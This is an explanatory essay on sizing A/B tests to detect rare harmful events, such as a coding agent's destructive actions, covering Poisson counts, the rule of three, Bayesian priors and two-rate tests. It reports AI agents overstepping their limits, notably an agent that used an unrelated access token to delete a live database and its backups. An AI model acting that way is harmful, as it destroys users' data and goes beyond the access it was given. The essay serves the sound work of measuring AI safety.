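# Sample sizes needed to detect increases in rare harmful events in A/B tests

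## What an A/B test counts and which errors it can make

An A/B test compares two versions of a product on live traffic. Software assigns each user at random to one of two groups, or arms. The control arm gets the old version, the treatment arm gets the new one, and after a set period the experimenter compares the arms on some outcome, such as the share of users who clicked a button. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft alone runs about 100,000 of these tests a year. Most of these tests measure common events. The same method can measure harm. The maker of a very large product may care about harms that occur once in a million uses, but a test with more than enough users to measure clicks may record none of them.

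For example, a company might sell a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands for a developer. The old version asks the user before doing anything risky. The new version is faster because it asks less often, and the company wants to know whether it also does more damage.

Random assignment gives both arms of an A/B test about the same mix of people and tasks, so a difference too large for chance must come from the version. Users who have switched the confirmations off themselves may differ in other ways from users who have left them on. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the AI developer's own products, found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt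 the agent more, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, and they may well bring it harder work. A gap in damage between users with confirmations off and users with them on could therefore come from differences in experience, interruptions or task difficulty.

The assignment has to be random. Kohavi and colleagues describe an advertising study with a planned even split in which one design received 65,495 impressions and the other 83,331. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. The advertising system had been selecting who saw each design, so the comparison was invalid regardless of sample size.

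### Sessions and destructive actions

The company in the example counts exposure in sessions. A session is one continuous use of the product by one user. For each session, the company records whether the agent committed a destructive action, meaning an unrequested deletion or overwriting of data, or other serious damage to data or systems. A session with three such deletions counts once. Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026), in *ANI-Gamut*, similarly record one yes-or-no safety outcome per run for agents that configure computer networks.

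A yes-or-no record of serious harm is easy to analyse, but it discards severity, so the count depends heavily on how "serious" is defined. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran small AI models on database tasks with built-in hazards and counted 392 trials in which protected data was permanently lost. In 215 of them, the only loss was a backup copy of one table. An experimenter who did not consider the loss of a backup serious would have cut the count by more than half, even though the agents behaved the same way.

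An incident from April 2026 clearly counts as a harmful event. A coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, ran into a credential mismatch while working in a test environment. Kaya and colleagues report that the agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database, along with the backups on that volume. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor. The hosting provider, Railway, later recovered the data. It now holds such deletions for 48 hours before they become final (Railway, 2026).

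In the company's records this would be a single "yes". Nobody has published how many comparable sessions ended without incident, so the case cannot show whether such deletions happen once in a thousand sessions or once in a hundred million. Collecting more cases does not solve this problem. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) assembled 487 records of public disclosures about AI agents, 92 of them safety failures with no attacker involved. They state that the registry has no deployment totals to use as denominators and cannot yield failure rates. A rise in reports from one year to the next could mean that agents got worse, that more agents were in use, or that journalists paid more attention.

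### Why the published rates do not fit

Anthropic's study does have a denominator, a sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. A tool call is a single use by the model of an outside function, such as running a command or sending a message. Claude classified 0.8% of these calls, about 8,000, as irreversible. This is not a rate of destruction, because an action can be irreversible without destroying anything.

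Being irreversible is different from being destructive. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which can't be recalled but usually does no damage. The PocketOS deletion was destructive but turned out to be reversible. Anthropic also notes that some of the sampled actions may have been simulations, since it cannot see what happens on the customer's end.

Anthropic also counted calls rather than sessions, because it could not link the calls on its public interface into sessions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 355,942 tool calls in 5,851 real coding sessions, about 61 per session. Of these calls, 1,148, or 0.3%, matched patterns for irreversible commands such as recursive deletes. At that rate per call, the share of sessions containing a match could be one in five, if each matching call occurred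 in a different session, or under 1%, if they all came from a few dozen sessions of heavy file cleanup. Pattern matching also cannot distinguish a deletion the user asked for from one that nobody wanted.

Nobody appears to have published a rate of destructive actions per session in ordinary use. The closest study is *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which examined 20,574 real coding-agent sessions and found 11 episodes of damage that was hard to reverse. That is about 535 episodes per million sessions, though I would not rely on this figure.

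The study could detect damage only if a developer complained about it in the conversation, and it covered only developers who had chosen to make their logs public. A language model assigned the severity labels and matched human experts on 64% of a test sample. Besides the 11 episodes, it labelled 1,361 as easily reversed damage, the next category down. If 1% of those belonged in the more severe category, the rate would more than double. Some of the 11, such as one in which an agent finalised a software release without permission, are not destructive in the sense used here.

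Staged trials measure how often agents do harm when a trap is present. They don't give the rate of harm in ordinary work, where the frequency of traps is unknown. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tested two commercial coding agents on replays of ten real incidents. Both agents repeated one of the deletions in every session, and in the other nine replays each agent did harm in 0 of 27 sessions. Those 27 sessions are weak evidence of a low rate, because an agent that did harm in one of every twenty sessions would still have about a 25% chance of doing none in 27. *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of 635,886 public agent sessions, provides a large denominator for a rate in ordinary work, but there is no published count of destructive actions to use as the numerator.

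So the company in the example starts without a trustworthy baseline rate, the probability of a destructive action per session under the old version.

### How much a small count varies

Suppose each of n sessions independently has the same probability p of containing a destructive action. The number of sessions with a destructive action then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Its mean is np, and its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is np(1 − p). For a button that 47% of users click, the variance is about half the mean. If p is one in a million, 1 − p is 0.999999, so the variance almost equals the mean.

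The rest of the distribution simplifies as well. The probability of no events at all is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is very nearly e^(−np). Write λ for np, the expected count. Going from k events to k + 1 multiplies the binomial probability by

(n − k)/(k + 1) × p/(1 − p),

and while k is tiny beside n, and p tiny beside 1, this factor is almost exactly λ/(k + 1). Starting from e^(−λ) and multiplying k times gives

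P(k events) = e^(−λ) λᵏ / k!

The count of harmful events follows a Poisson distribution, which depends only on the product of the number of sessions and the event rate. Ten million sessions at one event per million therefore produce the same spread of counts as one million sessions at ten per million.

For one million sessions at a rate of one event per million, λ is 1. The formula gives a 36.8% chance of no events, 36.8% of one, 18.4% of two and 8.0% of three or more. If two arms each run a million sessions with the same version of the agent, their counts will differ 69% of the time. A difference of two events against zero is therefore almost no evidence that two versions have different rates.

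The standard deviation of a count, its typical distance from the mean, is the square root of the variance and so of the expected count. It is about 10 (10%) for an expected count of 100, and about 100 (1%) for one of 10,000. Even if every label in Tang and colleagues' data were right, their count of 11 episodes would have a chance error of about 3.3, or 30%. Counts vary more than the Poisson formula implies when sessions are not fully independent, as happens in practice because one badly configured project can produce several deletions in a row.

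### Three meanings of a one-in-a-million rise

The absolute rise is the treatment rate minus the baseline rate, and the relative rise is that difference divided by the baseline rate. "A one-in-a-million rise" specifies only the absolute rise. It could mean a change from zero to one per million, a doubling from one to two per million, or an addition of one per million to any other baseline. The table shows what each case would look like with ten million sessions in each arm.

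| Old rate per million | New rate per million | Relative rise | Expected counts, old and new | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | undefined | 0 and 10 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 2 | 100% | 10 and 20 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 101 | 1% | 1,000 and 1,010 | 45 |
| 535 | 536 | 0.2% | 5,350 and 5,360 | 103 |

The expected gap is ten events in every row. It is clear when the baseline is zero, but at a baseline of 535 per million it can't be distinguished from chance variation, which moves the gap by about a hundred events in either direction. The required number of sessions therefore depends heavily on the baseline, which nobody has measured well.

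A baseline of exactly zero is plausible only if the old version cannot do the damage, for instance because it lacks permission to delete anything. Confirmation prompts don't ensure this, because people approve requests they haven't read and many turn the prompts off. For the coding agent, the realistic case is an increase of one per million over some unknown baseline.

The added harm is the same in all of these cases. If the product handles one billion sessions a year, a rise of one per million means 1,000 extra incidents a year, nearly three a day. At a baseline of 535 per million, the company would already have 535,000 incidents a year and might reasonably worry about those first, but the extra 1,000 would still harm people. One per million is how much extra harm the company is prepared to overlook, and nothing suggests that removing confirmations would raise the rate by so little.

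### False alarms and missed rises

An A/B test can give a false alarm, which means detecting a difference between versions that are equally safe, or it can miss a real increase in harmful events. The false-alarm rate is the probability of a false alarm when the versions are equally safe. Power is the probability that the test detects an increase of a stated size when that increase exists.

A simplified case shows the trade-off between false alarms and missed increases. Suppose the company knows that the old rate is exactly one per million, runs only the new version for one million sessions, and raises the alarm at three or more destructive actions. If the rate hasn't changed, the alarm still goes off 8.0% of the time. If the rate has doubled, the alarm goes off 32% of the time, so the company misses the doubling in about two cases out of three. Raising the threshold to four events cuts the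 false-alarm rate to 1.9%, but it also cuts the power to 14%. With one million sessions, no threshold gives both a low false-alarm rate and high power. With ten million sessions and a threshold of 16 events, the false-alarm rate is 4.9% and the power is 84%. A real A/B test needs more sessions than this, because the company has to estimate the old rate from a control arm, and that arm's count also varies by chance.

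Kohavi and colleagues give the industry default as a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. The 5% is normally two-sided, meaning half covers cases where the new version looks worse by chance and half covers cases where it looks better. Unless noted otherwise, the sample sizes below assume these settings and the normal approximation, which replaces the distribution of counts with a bell curve. The bell curve fits very small counts poorly, so those results need to be checked with an exact calculation.

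Tests with low power can miss real effects, and the effects they do detect tend to be exaggerated, because only a very large apparent effect can reach statistical significance in a small test. Kohavi and colleagues re-examined a published test in which rounded buttons appeared to raise clicks by 55%, based on 919 visits. By their calculation, detecting even a 2% relative improvement at that click rate takes about 516,000 users in each arm. Their own experiment on a theme park's website, with 2.9 million users, found a rise of 0.16%, which chance could easily explain.

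The default settings come from work where errors do little harm, such as losing a little revenue by missing a better button. In the coding-agent test, a false alarm delays a faster product, but a miss sends a more destructive one to every user. A test with 80% power misses an increase of the size it was designed to detect one time in five. A company could sensibly ask for 95% power, which requires either a larger test or a looser significance threshold that allows more false alarms. A result of "no significant difference" is reassuring only if the test had a good chance of detecting a harmful increase.

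## What zero observed events can rule out

A trial of the coding agent on 400,000 sessions may end without a destructive action. That result can rule out high rates of destructive actions, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. The more sessions the trial includes, the lower the rates it can rule out. People can mistake a clean record for proof of safety. *Estimating Event Probabilities using Zero Failure Data* (Breitung and Maes, 2015) describes a 2013 programme on Canada's public broadcaster in which a speaker called the safety of certain gas pipeline joints "absolute" because nobody had ever reported a failure at the site.

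### The rule of three

If each session independently has the same probability p of containing a destructive action, n sessions are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, as before. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

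If none of the n users in a test has a harmful event, we can rule out event rates above 3/n with 95% confidence, because any higher rate would have produced at least one event more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Louis worked on the problem in 1981, and Hanley and Lippman-Hand made the rule known to doctors in 1983 with *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Their examples included a surgeon with a perfect record and an airline with no fatal accidents.

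Twelve years later, as keyhole surgery was spreading, some surgeons claimed complication rates of zero. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The upper bound on that risk ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. The approximation is good even for small samples. With 20 patients, it gives an upper bound of 15%, compared with an exact 14%.

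With no events, the textbook confidence interval (the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors) runs from zero to zero, so it is useless. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper in an emergency-medicine journal, warns that the common approximate methods cannot handle zero events and that clinical studies often report no interval in that case.

For the coding agent, zero events in 400,000 sessions put an upper bound of 7.5 per million sessions on the event rate. Lowering that bound to one per million would take about three million sessions with no events.

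| Clean sessions | 95% upper bound per million | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is one per million |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 7.5 | 67% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.0 | 37% |
| 3,000,000 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.3 | under 0.01% |

These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% for the upper tail, which raises the numerator from 3 to 3.69 and the bound for 400,000 sessions to 9.2 per million. The calculation assumes that sessions are independent and that the labeller (the person, rule or model that decides whether a session contained a destructive action) misses no events. If events are clustered or missed, the real bound is higher.

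The company can't count on seeing zero events, as the last column shows. If the true rate is exactly one per million, three million sessions will almost certainly contain an event. For an 80% chance of no events in three million sessions, the true rate would have to be about one in 13 million. A single event in those sessions raises the upper bound from 3/n to 4.74/n, or 1.6 per million, and two events raise it to 2.1 per million. Three million sessions is therefore the minimum for a bound of one per million, and is likely to be enough only if the agent's true rate is much lower.

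### Rates, future events and the probability of safety

The bound is a rate per session, though people often take it for the chance that the harm will ever happen. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . Medical powers of three*, writes that if an event does not occur among 100 people, there is "up to a 3% chance of seeing it in practice". The 3% applies to each new patient, so a doctor who treats 100 more patients at a 3% risk has a 95% chance of seeing the event at least once.

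The chance of at least one event in n further sessions at rate p is 1 − e^(−np). At a rate of one per million, that chance is 33% for 400,000 sessions and 63% for a million. After only 400,000 sessions with no events, the company can't rule out 7,500 events in a year of one billion sessions.

If the true rate equals the rule of three's upper bound, a second run of the same length has an expected count of three events, and it will contain more than three 35% of the time. The 3 is therefore not a limit on the number of future events, a misreading that *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) criticises.

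When an agent can build on its earlier progress, risk can grow faster than in proportion to the number of attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a published test in which two Gemini models failed all ten tries at each of four steps of a task. At 97.5% confidence, those failures rule out a chance above 1% of completing the whole task for up to 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only ten if the agent keeps the steps it has passed. Both figures assume that the agent does no better in deployment than from the test's prepared starting points, which the test cannot check.

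The probability that the product is safe depends on how likely a fault seemed before the test, as well as on the clean record. Suppose the new version either has a fault that causes one destructive action per million sessions or has no fault and never causes any. If the fault exists, three million sessions would still pass without a destructive action 5% of the time. The upper bound on the rate is therefore one per million whatever the engineers believed beforehand, but the clean record should lower their probability of a fault from 90% to 31%, or from 1% to 0.05%, depending on where they started.

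### Published zeros without a denominator

All of these calculations require the sample size, n, but some AI developers publish a zero result without it. For an October 2026 audit in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) looked for one zero or near-zero safety result from each of eight developers, in documents dated between January 2025 and August 2026.

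Three of the results had counts, all from tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reported 0 successes in 10 runs of one task, Anthropic 0 of 4 reverse-engineering challenges solved, and Google DeepMind 0 of 13 hacking challenges solved. If these were independent trials, the results would be consistent with success rates as high as 26%, 53% and 21%, respectively. Singh cautions against treating them that way, because the units differ. Anthropic gave its model 30 attempts at each challenge and Google between 5 and 30, and both counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Failing a challenge is therefore stronger evidence than failing a single attempt, though attempts at the same challenge are unlikely to be independent.

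The claims that Singh selected from Amazon, xAI, Meta and Microsoft had no denominator. Microsoft's claim was a 0% rate of self-harm defects for a small language model. Without a count or a rounding rule, 0% could mean any rate below 0.5% (5,000 per million). Singh found no qualifying document from the eighth developer, Mistral. Singh took only one claim per developer, and a developer that omits the denominator in one claim may give it in others, so the audit can't show how common the omission is.

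*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) found a similar gap in a preliminary review of nine public documents, which gave exact numbers of both harmful cases and trials for only one outcome. Even exact counts can use the wrong unit. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had led its older model Claude 2 to a response worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users. Developers and testers likewise gave little context beyond the score across the 101,955 results in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a database of published AI evaluations.

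### Bayesian bounds

A Bayesian analysis does give a probability that the event rate p is below some value, but it needs a prior, a distribution that describes beliefs about p before the data arrive. The usual choice is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose density is proportional to p^(a−1)(1 − p)^(b−1). After n sessions with no events, the distribution becomes Beta(a, b + n), and its 95th percentile is the 95% upper bound on p.

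With a uniform prior (a = b = 1), every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before the test, and the 95% upper bound after n clean sessions is about 3/(n + 1), nearly the same as the rule of three's 3/n. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = ½) puts more weight near 0 and 1. After n clean sessions, the posterior density at small rates is roughly proportional to p^(−½)e^(−np), with 95% of the probability below about 1.92/n. For 400,000 clean sessions, switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior lowers the bound from 7.5 to 4.8 per million. A bound of one per million requires 1.9 million clean sessions instead of three million. Values of a and b even closer to zero can make the bound arbitrarily low.

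Statisticians use all of these priors to express having no information. The choice between them hardly matters with ordinary amounts of data, but with zero events it changes the required sample size by more than a third. Tuyl and colleagues favour the uniform prior. In *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, Semkow (2023) concluded that classical statistics had no acceptable solution for detectors that have recorded no events, then compared several priors for this case.

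Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that analysts should use a prior that reflects what they already know. A uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the agent destroys data in more than half of its sessions, which nobody believes. Their example, taken from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a new contrast medium, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer. The old one causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and 167 patients have received the new one without any reaction. The rule of three allows a risk of up to 1.8%, twelve times the old one. Winkler and colleagues instead use a prior whose mean is the old risk, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the estimated risk is 0.022% and the 95% upper bound is 0.11%.

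That bound is below the old agent's known risk, so the new agent looks safer, but the data contribute little to this conclusion. The beta prior that Winkler and colleagues fitted already implies an 89% probability that the new agent is safer than the old one, and the 167 patients raise it only to 96%. If the new agent had exactly the old risk, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients. Informative priors make sense when they are based on good information, but the maker of the coding agent has no trustworthy baseline to build one from and has a commercial interest in a favourable answer. It could report the bound under several priors, including one that a sceptic would accept.

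Winkler and colleagues also show that a cautious bound on the false-positive rate can produce an incautious decision, because it makes a real illness look less likely. Smith's newborn daughter was the first child to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives, for a disorder that affects one baby in 250,000. Using the cautious bound of 3/13,000 as the false-positive rate gives her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using Winkler and colleagues' best estimate of 1 in 14,000 gives 5.3%.

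In an A/B test, using the upper bound on the old version's event rate as the baseline can hide an increase in harm. Suppose the old version had no events in 400,000 sessions and the company cautiously takes the upper bound, 7.5 per million, as its baseline. A new version that causes five events per million sessions would then look like an improvement, even though the old rate might have been zero.

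### How strongly a clean record favours the lower rate

A likelihood ratio avoids the choice of a prior by comparing two specific rates. It divides the probability of the data under the higher rate by their probability under the lower one, and the odds between the two rates change by that factor. Kaur uses it to define the evidential ceiling of a test, the largest factor by which one result can move belief within a fixed testing budget. For a clean run of n trials the ratio is

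[(1 − higher rate)/(1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

Kaur applies this to a run of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests. Suppose the model gives a harmful response either once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. A run with no harmful responses is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, so someone who began with even odds should still put the probability of the higher rate at 43%. A run with one harmful response is 1.54 times as likely under the higher rate, because the harmful response contributes a factor of 2 and the 519 clean responses reduce it. Neither result is strong evidence, but the run with one harmful response is stronger evidence than the clean run.

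At higher rates the order reverses. When comparing rates of 1% and 0.5%, 520 trials with no harmful responses favour the lower rate by a factor of about 14. With one harmful response, the result still favours the lower rate by a factor of 6.8, because the higher rate would have produced about five. Kaur concludes that existing test sets are large enough for common harms but far too small for rare ones. Even 100,000 independent trials with no harmful responses shift the odds towards a halved rate by less than a factor of two if the higher rate is below about 14 per million.

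One million coding-agent sessions with no destructive actions are only weak evidence that the rate is one per million rather than two. The chance of seeing none is 36.8% at the lower rate and 13.5% at the higher rate, so zero events favour the lower rate by a factor of about 2.7. If both rates were equally likely beforehand, the lower one now has a 73% probability. One event would still favour the lower rate, by a factor of 1.4, while two would favour the higher rate by a factor of 1.5. Favouring the lower rate by a factor of 20 would take three million sessions with no events, and even if the true rate is one per million, that many sessions would have no events only 5% of the time.

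For small rates, zero events in n sessions favours the lower of two rates by a factor of e^(nd), where d is the difference between them, so the factor does not depend on the baseline rate. A million sessions with no events favours 100 per million over 101 per million by a factor of e, the same as for any two small rates that differ by one per million. But at a rate of 100 or 101 per million, a million sessions with no events would essentially never happen.

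Kaur points out that better tests can increase the evidence a clean result can provide more efficiently than more prompts can. If an expert's attack campaign broke 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones, one campaign that failed to break a model would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate. These percentages are illustrative, and the campaign would measure how a model behaves under attack, whereas the company wants to compare rates of destructive actions in ordinary sessions. Live sessions, unlike test prompts, come from the use the company cares about. Kaur notes that a clean run on test prompts puts no limit on harm in deployment unless something links the two.

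### Why the bound cannot detect a rise

The rule of three bounds the event rate in one arm, using only that arm's sessions. If both arms of an A/B test have 400,000 sessions and no events, the rule puts each rate between zero and 7.5 per million with 95% confidence, so the new version could be safer or more harmful than the old one. If the old version's rate is zero and the new version's is one per million, the treatment arm will still have no events 67% of the time.

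Observing no harmful events in the treatment arm limits how much the new version could have increased their rate. The increase can't exceed the new rate, because the old rate can't be negative, so three million sessions without an event exclude an increase of more than one event per million sessions. This works only for a version that does almost no harm. At a baseline of 100 events per million sessions, three million sessions would contain about 300 events, and this bound would not apply.

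Quigley, Revie and Dawson (2013), in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, object to using the upper bound in comparisons. An analyst who uses the observed rate for an old treatment and the upper bound for a new one is comparing a best estimate with a worst case, and the pessimism accumulates when several bounds are combined. They propose estimating the risk for each treatment as x/n if there were x events and as 2/(5n) if there were none. The formula approximates an estimator that Quigley and Revie (2011) developed in *Estimating the Probability of Rare Events*, partly because they objected to choosing a special method only after seeing a zero.

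In one of their examples, a hospital had two complications in 500 feeding-tube insertions, a rate of 0.4%. It then changed its procedure and inserted 125 tubes without a complication. By the rule of three, the new risk could be up to 2.4%. Their formula gives 0.32%, which they interpret as a reduction from 0.4%.

A worst case does make a poor estimate, but the proposed alternative does not test whether the risk fell. If the complication rate were still 0.4%, 125 tubes would go in without a complication 61% of the time. The formula also gives a figure below the old rate p for any event-free series longer than 0.4/p. At that length, a treatment that has changed nothing would produce no events 67% of the time. For the coding agent, with an old rate of one event per million sessions, slightly more than 400,000 sessions without an event would count as an improvement.

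Nobody appears to have published a reply to the objection. A defender of the rule could say that it was meant to give an upper bound, not an estimate, and that the pessimism from adding bounds is avoidable. If a company sees none of the ten kinds of damage it tracks, adding ten separate bounds gives 30/n, but applying the rule once to the combined count gives 3/n. Winkler and colleagues had already suggested reporting the whole distribution of the rate instead of a single worst case. That would remove the mismatch between estimate and bound, though with zero events the result would depend heavily on the prior.

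Detecting a difference between two rates takes far more data than bounding one rate. According to Kaur's figures, 299 prompts with no harmful events are enough to put an upper bound of 1% on one model's harm rate, but if that rate is 1%, an experimenter needs about 4,670 prompts per model to show with 80% power that a second model has half the rate.

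## How two small event counts are compared

Suppose the coding agent's A/B test ends with four destructive actions in the treatment arm and none in the control arm, after equal numbers of sessions. The company needs to know how likely such a gap would be by chance if the two versions were equally safe. That probability seems to depend on the baseline rate, which the company does not know.

Przyborowski and Wilenski published a test in 1940 that does not need the baseline. In their example, a sample drawn from a sack of clover seed before shipping contained no seeds of dodder, a weed, but the buyer's sample contained three. The buyer wants to know whether chance could explain the difference.

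### The conditional test

The test treats the total number of events as fixed and uses only how they divide between the arms. If the versions have the same event rate and the arms have the same number of sessions, each event is equally likely to fall in either arm. The number of events in the treatment arm then behaves like the number of heads in the same number of fair coin tosses as there were events.

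The algebra is short. Let the treatment and control counts be Poisson with expected counts λ₁ and λ₀, so that their total is Poisson with expected count λ₁ + λ₀. The probability of x treatment events, given k events in all, is the probability of the pair (x, k − x) divided by the probability of a total of k. The exponential terms cancel, which leaves a binomial distribution:

P(x treatment events, given k in total) = k!/(x!(k − x)!) × qˣ(1 − q)^(k − x), where q = λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₀)

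Multiplying both rates by ten leaves q unchanged because, for arms of a given size, q depends on the ratio of the rates and not on the baseline rate. If the rates are equal, q is the treatment arm's share of the sessions, which is one half when the arms are the same size. *Patient recruitment forecasting in clinical trials using time-dependent Poisson-gamma model* (2024) uses the same calculation to check whether patients joined a clinical trial at the same rate in two periods.

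The p-value is the probability, if the rates are equal, of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one. A one-sided test counts only splits that go against the new version, and a two-sided test with equal arms doubles that probability. If the new version has four events and the old version has none, the one-sided p-value is (½)⁴, or 6.25%, and the two-sided p-value is 12.5%, so neither test is significant at the 5% level. Five events against none gives 3.1% one-sided and 6.25% two-sided, which is significant only on the one-sided test, and six against none is significant on both.

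| Events in control | Fewest treatment events for a one-sided 5% test | Fewest treatment events for a two-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 12 |
| 5 | 13 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 23 |

This calculation does not use the number of sessions, so four events against none cannot pass the conditional test whether each arm had a thousand sessions or a billion. The number of sessions does affect the estimated size of the increase, which is four per million sessions if each arm had a million and four per billion if each had a billion.

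Even a significant result may leave the size of the difference very uncertain. In 1952 Chapman derived a confidence interval for the ratio of two rates from the same binomial distribution. If the new version has six events and the old one has none, the 95% interval runs from 1.18 to infinity, so the new version's rate of harmful events could be 18% higher than the old version's or a thousand times as high.

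The last row of the table corresponds to a realistic scale. If the rate doubles from one to two per million and each arm has ten million sessions, the expected counts are 10 and 20. Those counts give a two-sided p-value of 9.9%, so the company would not detect the doubling even if the observed counts matched the expected ones exactly.

### Why the conditional test is conservative

The conditional test is conservative, meaning that its actual false-alarm rate is below the stated one, because events come in whole numbers. With five events in total, the two lowest possible one-sided p-values are 3.1%, for five against none, and 18.8%, for four against one. No split gives a p-value in between, so a test with a 5% threshold has an actual false-alarm rate of 3.1%. With four events or fewer, no split gives a p-value below 5%, so the false-alarm rate is zero.

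If both versions are equally safe and the expected count is two events per arm, the total will be five or fewer 79% of the time, and a two-sided 5% test cannot produce an alarm with so few events. Averaged over all possible totals, the test's false-alarm rate is about 0.5%. The same strictness makes the test miss real increases.

The conditional test's real false-alarm rate rises only slowly toward the nominal 5% as counts grow. Gu, Ng and colleagues simulated one-sided 5% tests in *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, with equal arms and 11 to 60 expected events in each. The real rate was 4% or lower in 66% of these settings.

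One of two fixes statisticians have proposed is to decide borderline results at random, as the conditional test in Peña's *Sample Sizes to Compare Two Poisson Rates* (2012) does. If the new version had four events and the old version had none, a one-sided test would report an increase with 80% probability, which brings the false-alarm rate for that total to exactly 5%. This is useful in theory, but a company would struggle to justify to its users releasing a new version because of a random draw.

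The other fix, the mid-p correction, adds half the probability of the observed split to the full probability of more extreme splits. With this correction, a split of four events to none has a one-sided p-value of 3.1%, which is significant at the 5% level, while the two-sided test needs five to none. In the same equal-arm simulations by Gu and colleagues, the corrected test's false-alarm rate was always between 4% and 6%. They still found it conservative at smaller counts.

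### The E-test

A different approach is to stop treating the total as fixed. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004), in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, proposed a test that considers every pair of counts the experiment could have produced. They call it the E-test because it uses an estimated p-value. With equal arms, it works as follows:

1. Divide the difference between the counts by the square root of their sum. For four against none, this gives 4/√4 = 2.
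2. Estimate the expected count in each arm, assuming equal rates, as half the total. Here that is two.
3. Add up the probabilities of all pairs of Poisson counts with that expected value whose standardised difference is at least as large as the observed one.

For four events against none, the two-sided E-test gives a p-value of 4.1%, so the difference is significant at the 5% level under the E-test but not under the conditional test. For the clover seed, with three events against none, the two-sided p-value is 25% under the conditional test and 8.8% under the E-test. A one-sided E-test gives 4.4%, so even that difference would be significant at the 5% level.

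The two tests give different p-values because only the conditional test treats the total of four events as fixed. Its p-value is the chance that all four would land in the same arm if the versions were equally safe, which is one in eight. The E-test also includes experiments with other totals. With two expected events per arm, 43% of experiments would have three or fewer events in total, and no split of so few events is as extreme as four against none by the E-test's measure. Including those experiments lowers the p-value.

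One argument for the conditional test is that experiments with three events are irrelevant to a company that has seen four. Another is that the test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every possible baseline, while the E-test relies on an estimate of the baseline that could be wrong. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson computed the exact false-alarm rates of both tests by summing over all pairs of counts. The E-test's rate exceeded the nominal level only occasionally and by a negligible amount, while the conditional test's was always too low. The E-test also had more power, especially at small counts.

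They then calculated how many units of exposure each group needs for a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. A unit is any fixed amount, such as a million sessions.

| Expected events per unit in the two groups | Units per group, conditional test | Units per group, E-test |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 and 0.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 1.5 and 0.5 | 14 | 12 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 95 | 89 |
| 10 and 8 | 29 | 28 |

In the first row, the conditional test's actual false-alarm rate is 0.8%, compared with 4.4% for the E-test. In the last row, where each group has more than 200 expected events, the choice of test barely matters.

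The saving can be larger if the old version causes no harm. Suppose the new version is expected to cause six destructive actions during the test. A two-sided conditional test detects the increase only if the new version causes at least six, which happens 55% of the time. The E-test requires at least four, which happens 85% of the time.

The E-test also does much better at showing that a rise exceeds some margin. In one example, the true expected counts are 4 and 1 per unit, and the experimenter wants to show that the difference is more than 2. The conditional test needs 91 units per group, and the E-test needs 30. The conditional test can compare only ratios, so the experimenter has to convert the margin of 2 into a ratio of 3 to 1, which is close to the true ratio of 4 to 1 and therefore hard to distinguish from it. A company can make this conversion only if it knows its baseline.

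The E-test looks like a better choice than the conditional test for detecting harm, because its false-alarm rate is close to the stated rate and it misses fewer real increases. The company should choose the test before it sees the data. Otherwise it could see four events against none, pick the conditional test and report no significant difference.

### When the usual test of two proportions misleads

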